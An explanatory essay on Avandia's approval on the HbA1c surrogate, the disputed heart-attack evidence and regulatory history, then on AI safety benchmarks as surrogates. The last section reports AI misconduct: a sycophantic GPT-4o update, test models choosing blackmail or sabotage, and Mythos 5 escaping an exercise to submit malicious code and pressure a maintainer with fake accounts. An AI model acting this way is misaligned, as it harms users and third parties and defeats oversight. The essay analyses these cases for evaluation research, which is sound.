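# Rosiglitazone (Avandia), surrogate endpoints and the evaluation of AI safety

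## What was Avandia approved on, and how can such a measure mislead?

Rosiglitazone is a tablet for type 2 diabetes. SmithKline Beecham (later part of GlaxoSmithKline) began selling it as Avandia in 1999, and for a time it was the world's best-selling diabetes drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it because it lowered a laboratory measure of blood sugar. Nobody yet knew whether the people who took it would have fewer heart attacks or live longer. In 2007 a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies, linked the drug to heart attacks. European regulators suspended it in 2010. The FDA restricted it, then began to lift the restrictions in 2013.

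Avandia is a common example in arguments about surrogate endpoints. These are measures that investigators use in a trial because they are quicker or cheaper to observe than the event that matters to patients. Some researchers now describe AI benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) similarly, as stand-ins for a kind of safety that is hard to observe directly, so the drug's history is somewhat relevant to how far anyone should trust a test score.

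### Blood sugar as a stand-in for health

The hormone insulin moves sugar from the blood into the tissues. In most people with type 2 diabetes, the tissues respond weakly to insulin, which is called insulin resistance. Blood sugar rises once the pancreas can no longer make enough insulin to overcome the resistance (Lebovitz, 2019, *Thiazolidinediones*). Over years, the excess sugar damages small blood vessels in the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Many patients also develop disease of the large vessels, and heart disease is one of the main causes of death among them.

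Doctors track diabetes by measuring HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin (the oxygen carrier in red blood cells) that has sugar attached to it. It reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months, so a single sample is more informative than one morning's glucose reading. In the 1990s the American Diabetes Association advised doctors to bring it down towards 7%. Patients in the first American trials of Avandia started at about 9%.

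The proof that lowering HbA1c with tablets helped people with type 2 diabetes was still recent when the FDA reviewed Avandia. In 1998 Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, argued that nobody had shown that the sulfonylureas, then a standard class of diabetes tablet, did any good. Misbin (1999), the FDA physician who reviewed Avandia, recorded the remark in *Medical Officer's Review of New Drug Application* and answered it by citing the UK Prospective Diabetes Study, published in the *Lancet* in September 1998. The study followed 3,867 newly diagnosed patients for about ten years. Intensive treatment with sulfonylureas or insulin held HbA1c at 7.0%, against 7.9% with conventional care, and cut small-vessel complications by a quarter. Heart attacks fell by 16%, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance.

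Regulators had decent grounds for treating HbA1c as a guide to eye, kidney and nerve damage, but much weaker grounds for treating it as a guide to heart disease. Lebovitz cites survey data on Americans aged 50 or over that support this distinction. Coronary heart disease affected 8.7% of people with neither diabetes nor the metabolic syndrome (a cluster of abnormalities that goes with insulin resistance), 7.5% of those with diabetes alone, 13.9% of those with the syndrome alone and 19.2% of those with both. A survey cannot establish cause, but blood sugar seems to be a fairly small part of the risk to the heart. The pattern also explains why some doctors hoped that a drug aimed at insulin resistance would protect the heart.

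*The idolatry of the surrogate* (Yudkin, Lipska and Montori, 2011) also argues that outcomes such as blindness or kidney failure generally respond much less to treatment than surrogates do, so a large improvement in a laboratory value tends to make doctors and patients expect too much benefit.

### What regulators knew in 1999 and 2000

The FDA approved Avandia on 25 May 1999, for use alone or with the older drug metformin, according to The Pharma Letter's *Avandia approved in USA as competitor to Rezulin in diabetes market* (1999). The main measure of success in the supporting trials was the change in HbA1c. In two 26-week American trials with about 1,400 patients in total, those who took the highest dose, split over the day, ended with HbA1c roughly 1.5 percentage points lower than those on placebo, according to *Scientific Discussion* (2004), the European Medicines Agency's account of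 its assessment.

Part of that gap arose because most participants had to stop an earlier diabetes drug before the trial began. Misbin noted that in one of the two trials, HbA1c rose by 0.9 points on placebo and fell by 0.6 on Avandia. Avandia looked more ordinary when compared with glyburide, an old sulfonylurea. Over 52 weeks, HbA1c fell by 0.53 points on the higher dose of Avandia and by 0.72 on glyburide, a small enough difference for Avandia to meet the trial's preset test of being no worse.

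Rosiglitazone works by activating PPARγ, a receptor in the cell nucleus that switches many genes, above all in fat tissue. New fat cells form and store more fat under the skin, the liver holds less of it, and the tissues respond better to insulin. Because the cell has to make new proteins first, the full effect on blood sugar takes twelve weeks or longer. A drug that resets many genes can be expected to do more than lower sugar, and several of its other effects were plain before approval:

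- **Fluid retention.** Misbin counted oedema (swelling from retained fluid) in 4.8% of patients on Avandia alone and 1.3% on placebo. In trials that added Avandia to insulin, 2.5% of patients developed heart failure, against 1% on insulin alone, according to EMA.
- **Weight.** Patients in the 52-week trial gained almost 3 kg on the higher dose, compared with 1.9 kg on glyburide.
- **Cholesterol.** LDL cholesterol, the kind that doctors try to lower to protect the heart, rose by about 19 mg/dL from a starting level near 125 on the higher dose. HDL cholesterol, which usually goes with lower risk, rose as well, and the ratio of total cholesterol to HDL fell slightly, so the lipid changes did not all point towards harm.

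There were too few heart attacks in the early data to show whether Avandia raised the risk. Misbin found 22 among the 4,327 patients who had taken the drug, or 8.8 per 1,000 patient-years, compared with 7.9 per 1,000 in the comparison groups combined, and judged the two rates about the same. The cardiologist Steven Nissen, who co-wrote the 2007 meta-analysis and was a party to the later dispute, finds the early data more worrying. Nissen (2013), in *Rosiglitazone*, reports a hazard ratio of 1.8 for a wider group of events caused by poor blood supply. A hazard ratio compares the rate of events in treated and control patients, with 1 meaning no difference. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data at the usual standard, ran from 0.9 to 3.6, so the drug could have slightly lowered the risk or more than tripled it. Only 1,005 patients had taken the drug for a year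 or more.

Misbin recommended approval, but wrote that lower heart risk "cannot be assumed" and that the changes in weight and blood fats were concerning. As a condition of approval, Misbin asked for a further study of at least three years. Its proposed size was based on the number of patients needed to detect a rise in liver enzymes, because troglitazone, the first drug in the same class (the thiazolidinediones), had caused liver failure. Heart events were an additional measurement. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, drew on FDA reviewers' reports when it petitioned the agency to change the labels of the whole class, and listed heart function, weight gain, oedema and raised lipids among the hazards.

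European regulators took longer to approve the drug. EMA's scientific committee voted against it in October 1999 and reversed itself on appeal in March 2000, both times by a majority, according to EMA's *Background Information on the Procedure* (2004). EMA lists the authorisation date as 11 July 2000. The committee described blood sugar control as "a well-validated surrogate for outcome benefits", but also concluded that nobody could predict how the lipid changes would affect the heart over the long term. Some members wanted heart studies before any authorisation. The majority allowed the studies to follow authorisation because it had restricted the drug to patients with few alternatives. The company promised a study of heart structure and function in patients with mild heart failure, and a long-term study of cardiovascular illness and death that became the RECORD trial.

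### When a surrogate is valid

A clinical outcome is an event that matters to the patient in itself, such as a heart attack, heart failure or death. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) gives two requirements that a surrogate endpoint must meet to replace a clinical outcome. The surrogate must be strongly correlated with the outcome, and the treatment's effect on the surrogate must fully capture the treatment's net effect on the outcome.

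The statistician Ross Prentice gave the second requirement its formal version in 1989. In words, the treatment must affect the outcome only through the surrogate. Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome. The condition is then

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

which means that once the value of the surrogate is known, knowing who took the drug adds nothing to the prediction. If two groups of patients have identical HbA1c and the group on the drug has more heart attacks, the condition fails.

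A measure can correlate with survival across patients and still be a poor guide to whether a treatment helps or harms them. Thomas Fleming, a biostatistician, gave an example in a talk published in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). Patients with kidney failure become anaemic, and a trial compared a high dose of the anaemia drug Epogen with the standard dose. In both arms, each 10-point rise in haematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells, was associated with a 30% lower risk of death. The high dose raised haematocrit by nearly 10 points more than the standard dose. If the correlation had reflected the drug's effect, deaths would have fallen by at least a quarter, but they rose by 30%.

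Even Prentice's condition guarantees less than many users think. If it holds, a drug that does not change the surrogate does not change the outcome either. But *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* points out that a significant effect on the surrogate does not imply that the outcome has improved. For instance, a drug might change HbA1c only within a range where the risk stays the same.

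### How a surrogate fails

In a 1996 paper, Fleming and David DeMets classified the failures of surrogate endpoints by the surrogate's place among the causes of the disease and the effects of the treatment.

Sometimes the surrogate is a marker of the disease and plays no part in causing the harm. Pregnant women with HIV who have low counts of CD4 immune cells are more likely to pass on the virus, but according to Fleming, raising the count does not reduce transmission. In other cases a disease causes harm in several ways and the treatment blocks only the one that involves the surrogate, so patients benefit less than the laboratory value suggests. Relying on a surrogate can also lead investigators to reject an effective drug. When investigators gave gamma-interferon to children with an inherited immune disorder, serious infections fell by 70%, but the proposed surrogate, the ability of the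 children's cells to kill bacteria, did not change.

The failure that matters most for Avandia is that a drug can affect patients in ways the surrogate doesn't measure at all. Troglitazone, a drug in the same class, lowered blood sugar but also damaged the liver, and no HbA1c reading could have revealed that damage.

The best-known case came from cardiology. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the irregular beats. DeMets and colleagues estimate that hundreds of thousands of patients a year received them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared the drugs with placebo, only in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already been shown to suppress. Echt and colleagues published the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991.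 After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The death rate was therefore about 2.4 times as high on the drugs, though later writers often say it tripled. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, caused 43 deaths among patients on the drugs and 16 among those on placebo.

The same thing could happen with a diabetes drug, as an example with made-up numbers (not estimates for Avandia) shows. Suppose 6 in every 1,000 patients would have a heart attack during a trial without the drug. The drug lowers their blood sugar, which multiplies the risk by 0.9, but it also acts by another path, which multiplies the risk by 1.4. The net factor is 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26, so heart attacks rise from 6 to about 7.6 per 1,000. Someone who knew the exact benefit of lower blood sugar but looked only at the improved HbA1c would have predicted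 5.4.

The harm would also be hard to see. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial would need about 43,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6 to 7.6 per 1,000, whereas a few hundred patients are plenty to show a change in HbA1c. Even the larger trial would show only the net ratio of 1.26 because, as Fleming stresses, investigators can observe only the net effect and not the separate paths that make it up.

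DeMets and colleagues conclude from such cases that a surrogate that holds for one class of drugs may fail for another, or even for a different drug in the same class. The evidence for HbA1c came from sulfonylureas and insulin, and it concerned small-vessel damage. The European committee could fairly call HbA1c "well-validated" on that basis. But rosiglitazone belonged to a new class, and the committee went on to ask about its effect on the heart, which the older evidence could not show.

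A similar observation outside medicine is called Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The most quoted version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on the auditing of universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Drug development is a close parallel. A company that screens compounds for their ability to lower blood sugar puts pressure on a correlation that doctors first saw in patients who had taken none of those compounds.

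Strathern's wording is too strong for medicine, though. Blood pressure has been a target of treatment for decades, and DeMets and colleagues still count it as a validated surrogate for trials of blood-pressure drugs, although Yudkin and colleagues cite some that failed to prevent strokes. Whether a target remains a good measure depends on what else the treatment does to the patient. In 2000, nobody had run a trial that could establish this for rosiglitazone.

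## Did Avandia cause heart attacks?

By 2005 GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) had run dozens of trials of Avandia, most of them designed to measure blood sugar. The safety records listed occasional heart attacks, and pooling those records was the quickest way to look for a risk. GSK pooled them in 2005 and again in 2006, and sent the results to the FDA. According to Drug Discovery and Development, the company later stressed that it had volunteered the 2005 data and kept the agency up to date. American labels carried no warning about heart attacks until 2007, although the FDA had warned about heart failure in 2001 and 2006.

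The Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Report on GlaxoSmithKline and the Diabetes Drug Avandia* (2010) draws on GSK's internal documents. In March 2007 an academic adviser told GSK that the effect on the heart in its pooled trials was "small but real". In May GSK's head of research, Moncef Slaoui, wrote to other executives that the company, the FDA and an outside group had all reached comparable estimates of the increase in ischaemic events (those caused by poor blood supply to the heart), ranging from 30% to 43%. All three analyses used GSK's own trials, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than if they had used separate data.

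### The 2007 meta-analysis

The outside group was Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic. Nissen had asked GSK for individual patients' records. According to the Senate staff, GSK would release them only if its own statistician did the analysis, and Nissen refused. *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007) therefore used summaries from FDA documents, GSK's public trial registry and reports of two large trials, DREAM and ADOPT. DREAM compared Avandia with placebo in people at high risk of diabetes, and ADOPT compared it with metformin or glyburide in people who already had the disease.

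They found 42 usable trials. There were 86 heart attacks among the 15,560 patients assigned to Avandia and 72 among the 12,283 controls. The odds ratio was 1.43, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.03 to 1.98. An odds ratio divides the odds of an event in the treated group by the odds in the control group, and for events this rare it is almost the same as the ratio of the two risks. There were 39 deaths from cardiovascular causes in the Avandia group and 22 in the control group. The odds ratio for these deaths was 1.64, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.98 to 2.74.

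About 0.6% of the patients had a heart attack, so a 43% increase would mean two or three extra heart attacks per 1,000 patients, mostly over six months to a year. The added risk to one person would be small, but it would add up to many heart attacks because the drug was widely used, with annual sales of about $3.3 billion. In July 2007 FDA scientists estimated that Avandia was associated with some 83,000 excess heart attacks since its launch, though that total is only as reliable as the relative risk used to calculate it.

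Nissen and Wolski could only suggest how the drug might cause heart attacks. It raises LDL cholesterol, but they conceded that lipid changes alone could hardly act so fast. It also causes fluid retention, which makes the heart work harder and need more oxygen. That might provoke a heart attack in someone whose arteries are already narrow.

Before the paper was published, one of the journal's peer reviewers faxed the confidential manuscript to GSK. A GSK statistician checked it and wrote that there was "no statistical reason for disregarding the findings". The Senate staff contrast this with the company's public attacks on the study.

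### Why adding up the trials gives the opposite answer

The crude heart attack rate was slightly lower for patients on Avandia (86 of 15,560, or 0.55%) than for controls (72 of 12,283, or 0.59%). Two hypothetical trials show how this can happen even if the drug is harmful.

| | On the drug | On control |
|---|---|---|
| Trial A, low-risk patients | 6 of 3,000 (0.20%) | 1 of 1,000 (0.10%) |
| Trial B, high-risk patients | 20 of 1,000 (2.00%) | 45 of 3,000 (1.50%) |
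| Added together | 26 of 4,000 (0.65%) | 46 of 4,000 (1.15%) |

The drug does worse in each trial and better in the total because most of the patients who took it were in the trial where heart attacks were rare. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The Avandia trials had a similar imbalance. ADOPT had about two controls for every patient on Avandia, and it ran much longer than most of the other trials, so its patients had more time to have heart attacks. The 35 mostly short trials from GSK's registry had more patients on the drug (9,502) than controls (5,961).

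A meta-analysis avoids the problem by comparing patients only with others in the same trial. Nissen and Wolski used the Peto method. For each trial i, it takes the number of events observed on the drug, O, and subtracts E, the number expected if the drug had no effect and the trial's events fell on the two groups in proportion to their size. It then combines the differences:

ln(odds ratio) = Σ(Oᵢ − Eᵢ) / ΣVᵢ

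where V is the variance of O due to chance. In trial A, three-quarters of the patients took the drug, so 5.25 of the 7 heart attacks should be theirs, and they had 6. In trial B they should have had 16.25 of the 65 and had 20. The combined excess is 4.5, the variances add up to 13.3, and the odds ratio comes to 1.40. The crude totals would have given 0.56.

### How much weight could 158 heart attacks bear?

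The 2007 result rested on little data. Applying the same formula in reverse to the published interval gives about 13 more heart attacks than expected among patients on Avandia. If three or four of their heart attacks had turned out to be something else, the interval would probably have included 1. This was a real possibility, since there was no sign that anyone had independently checked the diagnoses in any trial except DREAM, and Nissen and Wolski did not have the investigators' definitions of a heart attack. They acknowledged both weaknesses. Without patient records, they also could not tell when events had occurred, or whether a patient who had a heart attack was the same one who later died.

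Critics also thought that Nissen and Wolski exaggerated the danger by leaving out six trials that had neither heart attacks nor cardiovascular deaths. In the Peto formula, a trial in which nobody had a heart attack has O, E and V all equal to zero, so it has no effect on the result. Such a trial gives no information about the ratio of the two risks, but it does suggest that both risks are low and that the difference between them is small.

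Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone: can meta-analysis accurately estimate excess cardiovascular risk given the available data?*, tested how much such choices mattered. They added 12 eligible trials without events, for a total of 54, and measured the difference in risk instead of the ratio. The rise in heart attacks then just missed significance (p = 0.06). But when they kept only comparisons where the groups differed solely in Avandia use, arguably the fairest test of the drug, the odds ratios rose, and the increases in heart attacks (p = 0.01) and cardiovascular deaths (p = 0.03) were both significant. Strokes and related events were slightly less common with Avandia, but that difference was far from significant.

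Friedrich and colleagues also re-examined a second meta-analysis from 2007, which had pooled four longer trials. Lebovitz gives its result as a relative risk of 1.42 for heart attack (1.06 to 1.93). When Friedrich and colleagues counted events by Nissen and Wolski's rules, the result was no longer significant (p = 0.07). Nearly every estimate of risk to the heart was above 1, but whether it was statistically significant depended on decisions that reasonable analysts could make either way.

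### RECORD

RECORD, the long-term study that European regulators had required in 2000, was already under way and might have settled the matter. Investigators assigned 4,447 patients to Avandia plus either metformin or a sulfonylurea, or to metformin and a sulfonylurea together, and followed them for an average of 5.5 years. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* (Xu and Rajaratnam, 2017) gives a hazard ratio of 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16) for the main outcome, admission to hospital or death from cardiovascular causes. The hazard ratio was 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63) for heart attack and 2.10 (1.35 to 3.27) for heart failure.

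GSK published interim results from RECORD in 2007, soon after Nissen and Wolski's paper. One of RECORD's authors had worried in an email that Nissen might add the trial's events to the meta-analysis and strengthen the case against the drug. When Friedrich and colleagues added them, the odds ratio for heart attack fell from 1.43 to 1.35 and remained significant, while the odds ratio for cardiovascular death fell from 1.64 to 1.08.

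RECORD's final heart attack result does not refute the estimate of 1.43, although it is often said to. Its interval, 0.80 to 1.63, includes that estimate as well as no effect. According to the Senate staff, GSK had known since at least 2004 that the trial was too small to answer questions about cardiovascular safety. RECORD also compared Avandia with metformin and a sulfonylurea, so a ratio near 1 means that Avandia did about as well as those drugs and does not show that it was harmless.

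RECORD was also open-label, meaning that patients and their doctors knew who was taking Avandia. Doctors decide whom to send to hospital and which events to report, and knowing the treatment can influence those decisions without their noticing. This bias could favour the drug if investigators trusted it, or count against it, especially after the alarm of May 2007. It matters most for RECORD's main outcome, which consisted largely of hospital admissions, and least for deaths.

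At the FDA's request, the Duke Clinical Research Institute re-examined the data and judged the events again. Its results confirmed the original ones, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*. This answers the charge that the original investigators misclassified events, but not concerns about the trial's size or the effects of doctors knowing which drug each patient took.

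### Patient records and newer models

In 2013 GSK launched a system that let outside researchers request patient-level data from its trials. Wallach, Wang and colleagues used it to obtain data from 33 Avandia trials with 21,156 patients for *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2020). Earlier meta-analyses had included 29 of these trials. In 26 of the 29, the patient records showed more heart attacks than GSK had listed in the summaries that people had argued over since 2007, and in five they showed fewer cardiovascular deaths.

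The fuller data still did not show clearly whether Avandia caused heart attacks. The ratios below are odds ratios, except RECORD's own results, which are hazard ratios.

| Analysis | Heart attack | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nissen and Wolski, 42 trials | 1.43 (1.03 to 1.98) | not analysed |
| RECORD, final results | 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63) | 2.10 (1.35 to 3.27) |
| Wallach and colleagues, patient data | 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51) | 1.54 (1.14 to 2.09) |
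| The same, with RECORD added | 1.11 (0.94 to 1.32) | 1.75 (1.41 to 2.18) |
| Patient data plus trials with summaries only | 1.09 (0.88 to 1.35) | not analysed |

Wallach and colleagues repeated the heart attack analysis with many combinations of data and method. Their odds ratios ranged from 1.07 to 1.30, but the confidence interval excluded 1 in only a few versions, each limited to the trials with patient data. But the crude heart attack rate was again lower on Avandia (1.24%) than on control (1.43%).

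Adding the trials without patient data lowered the estimate, and it isn't clear which figure is more reliable. Those trials were generally small, and many had a high or unclear risk of bias. Some began after 2007, when investigators may have steered patients with weak hearts away from the drug. But leaving out more than 100 trials because their records are unavailable is also a form of selection. Observational studies don't settle the question. *Evidence synthesis in harm assessment of medicines* describes a model that combined them with randomised trials and showed no significant rise in heart attacks. However, Wallach and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 16 observational studies in which patients on Avandia had more heart attacks, heart failure and deaths than patients on pioglitazone, a drug of the same class.

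*Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* (Röver, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed major cardiovascular events as a group in 54 Avandia trials and shows another weakness in the early counts. In 66% of the trials, a larger share of control patients than of Avandia patients dropped out early. Investigators therefore watched the Avandia patients for longer and had more time to record events, which could make the drug look worse in a simple count. The paper builds on an earlier model that allows for this by estimating how quickly events occur and how quickly patients leave.

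They also dropped the assumption, which Nissen and Wolski had made, that the drug multiplies risk by the same factor in every trial. In their version each trial has its own effect, drawn from a distribution:

ln(HRᵢ) ~ Normal(φ, η²)

Here HR is the hazard ratio in trial i, φ is the average effect on the logarithmic scale, and η measures how much the effect varies between trials. Setting η to zero restores the older assumption that the effect is the same in every trial. Letting η vary widened the intervals and generally reduced the estimated harm. The estimates fell because the trials with the largest apparent harm tended to be the big ones, and the new model gives big trials less relative weight.

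The more cautious model is not necessarily right, because it is also more likely to miss real harm. Röver and colleagues simulated a small drug programme of six trials. When the drug had no effect on average but its effect varied substantially between trials, the older assumption produced a false alarm in 28% of runs, against 3% for the new model. When the drug raised risk by 28% in every trial, the older assumption detected the increase in 51% of runs and the new model in 29%. The real Avandia data provide little information about the size of η, so the choice between the two depends partly on which error seems worse.

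### What the regulators did

In July 2007 an FDA advisory panel voted 20 to 3 that the evidence suggested Avandia raised the risk of heart problems, but the drug stayed on sale. Later that year the FDA added a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American label, about poor blood supply to the heart. According to the Press Herald, the label said that Avandia might increase the risk of heart attacks but that the data were inconclusive. European regulators recommended new warnings for patients with ischaemic heart disease.

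In 2010 the European Medicines Agency suspended Avandia. The FDA kept it on the market under a risk programme, and by 2011 patients could get it only from specialty mail-order pharmacies. Both agencies knew about the same trials, but their disagreement makes sense if the question was how much doubt to tolerate about a drug that patients could do without. In the placebo-controlled PROACTIVE trial, pioglitazone had lowered a combined measure of deaths, heart attacks and strokes (hazard ratio 0.84, 0.72 to 0.98), although the trial's broader main outcome narrowly missed significance. Because doctors could prescribe pioglitazone instead, they didn't need proof that Avandia caused heart attacks to stop prescribing it.

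GSK's guilty plea over Avandia establishes that the company failed to report safety data, but it is not evidence about what the drug does to the heart. In July 2012 the Justice Department announced that GSK would plead guilty to three criminal counts and pay $3 billion to settle a group of cases about several drugs. One count was for failing to report certain safety data on Avandia to the FDA. The counts were misdemeanours, and the failure lasted through 2007, according to Daily Maverick's *GlaxoSmithKline settles healthcare fraud case for $3 billion* (2012). GSK says it volunteered its pooled analyses in 2005, which could be true even if it withheld other data that the law required it to report.

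In November 2013, after the Duke review and a further advisory meeting, the FDA dropped its limits on which patients could take Avandia. It stated that the RECORD data "do not confirm the signal" from 2007, according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia*. It also released the manufacturer from a requirement to run a further study, so a new trial is unlikely to settle the question. On 16 December 2015 the agency ended the rest of the risk programme, and FDA (2015) reported that continued monitoring had found nothing new. By then few American doctors prescribed the drug, and most other countries had removed it from sale.

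### Heart failure, heart attacks and benefit

The evidence that Avandia causes heart failure is strong. The effect appears in RECORD, in the patient-level data and in DREAM, which compared Avandia with placebo in patients who did not yet have diabetes. Pioglitazone also raises the risk, and fluid retention, which was visible before approval, is a plausible mechanism. In the data that Wallach and colleagues used, 119 of 2,226 RECORD patients on Avandia developed heart failure, against 61 of 2,232 controls. That is about 26 extra cases per 1,000 patients over the trial. The 2007 meta-analysis implied roughly a tenth as many extra heart attacks per 1,000, though over a much shorter period.

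Nobody knows whether Avandia caused heart attacks. The better estimates suggest an increase of around 10% to 20%, but the data are compatible with anything from no increase to one of about 50%. The evidence doesn't support the common claim that Avandia was proved to cause heart attacks, or the claim that RECORD showed that it didn't.

The evidence of benefit is even weaker. No trial has shown that people who take Avandia have fewer heart attacks, live longer, or keep their sight and kidney function longer than they would on another treatment. When GSK's advisers discussed the DREAM trial in 2007, a Stanford cardiologist called the drug's effect in preventing diabetes very impressive, but asked what the point was if it didn't help the heart.

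Heart failure alone shows that HbA1c failed Prentice's condition for a valid surrogate, because the drug can lower a patient's blood sugar while overloading the heart with fluid.

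## Do AI safety benchmarks stand to safety as HbA1c stood to health?

Prentice's condition for a valid surrogate applies to AI with little change. If two models score the same on a safety benchmark, but one does more harm in use because of how its developer trained it, the benchmark fails the condition, as HbA1c did.

| | Avandia | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | HbA1c | Benchmark score |
| Outcome | Heart attack, heart failure | Harm in use |
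| What is new | A drug | A model or training method |
| Decision | FDA approval | Release by the developer |
| Later evidence | Outcome trials, side-effect reports | Monitoring, incident reports |

The two cases match least closely in who decides whether a product is released. The FDA could have kept Avandia off the American market, whereas AI developers generally decide when to release their own models. Benchmarks do have some legal weight in Europe. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) lists the places where the EU's AI Act relies on them, for example to decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk.

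Several researchers have applied the general idea of a surrogate to AI evaluation. The comparison with Avandia goes a step beyond their work. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) come closest to the medical usage in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*. They argue that no benchmark, however well designed, can show whether a proxy tracks the clinical outcome, because that requires data on the outcome. In one study they cite, health workers thought their notes were better when a language model helped, but they got no better at giving tests, such as those for malaria, to the patients who needed them.

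*Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* points out that benchmarks can mislead in either direction. Many health AI systems that were accurate on past data failed in practice, while some with modest benchmark results brought clinical benefits. The paper recommends using benchmarks to find promising models, but never to justify deploying them. A conference talk, *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, argues more generally that a surrogate can correlate with the goal and still be a bad thing to optimise. Evaluators should therefore ask whether improving the surrogate further still improves the goal.

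### What 210 safety benchmarks measure

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and finds that 166 (79%) reduce safety to a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

Cardiologists can measure harm by counting heart attacks because a heart attack is itself a harm. Safety benchmarks count passes and failures in the same way, but a failed item is usually a piece of text that a classifier or another model has labelled unsafe. The total may also mix trivial failures with grave ones. HarmBench, a widely used test of whether models comply with harmful requests, combines very different categories of harm in a single rate.

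A failure rate also leaves out how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest a simple correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

In one benchmark, the model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, so it failed about seven times as often on the second kind. In a collection of real conversations, sexual requests were also more than 100 times as common (5.93% against 0.05%). By the formula, the model would comply with a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and with a sexual one about nine times in 1,000, a difference of roughly 800 times. (The paper prints 1.2 in 1,000 for sexual content, which does not follow from its own formula.)

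Yu and colleagues describe benchmark scores as a "proxy-of-a-proxy". Designers turn an abstract idea of safety into prompts, then reduce the responses to a number. HbA1c is closer to the disease because it reflects the same excess sugar that damages small blood vessels. Of the 210 benchmarks, 143 (68%) use single exchanges, although people increasingly use models for long tasks.

The review also found that 170 benchmarks (81%) test only for risks that their designers knew about and defined in advance. A benchmark records only what its scoring rule covers, so most benchmark users are less able to notice other harms than the FDA was in 1999. Investigators in the Avandia trials recorded side effects of every kind alongside HbA1c, which is how Misbin learned about the drug's other effects.

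These percentages come from manual coding, and Yu and colleagues treat them as rough. The percentages also describe individual benchmarks, while developers normally use several and add red teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. But combining benchmarks doesn't help much if they share a weakness. Eriksson and colleagues cite evidence that safety benchmark scores correlate strongly with general ability, so a higher score may partly reflect a more capable model.

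### When scores and conduct came apart

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, is the AI case most like Avandia. The company completed the rollout on 25 April 2025 and began to reverse it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. It had generally scored well on fixed test sets, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured excessive agreement. OpenAI launched the update because of the good results despite the testers' concerns, just as the FDA had approved Avandia despite Misbin's concerns about weight and blood fats.

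User ratings were probably part of the cause. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and it also looks at such ratings when it tests a model on users. A tendency to please people would raise ratings in both training and testing, so the user test was a poor check on the training. The tests missed a change in behaviour, but the size of the harm is unknown because OpenAI mentions risks to mental health and does not say how many people were harmed.

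*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The test put a model in invented dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well lowered the rate to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

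Another training set worked better: conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. About 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of these conversations improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model also did better on the audit. Two models with about the same test score therefore behaved differently on the audit, depending on how they were trained, which Prentice's condition rules out. The audit is itself a test, so the experiment compares a narrow surrogate with a broader one and does not measure harm in use. The experiment also shows that a better score can reflect a real improvement.

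The next case began with an accident in July 2026, during a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a simulated network. The model went outside the exercise, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. UK AISI notes that the public does not get frontier models under these conditions.

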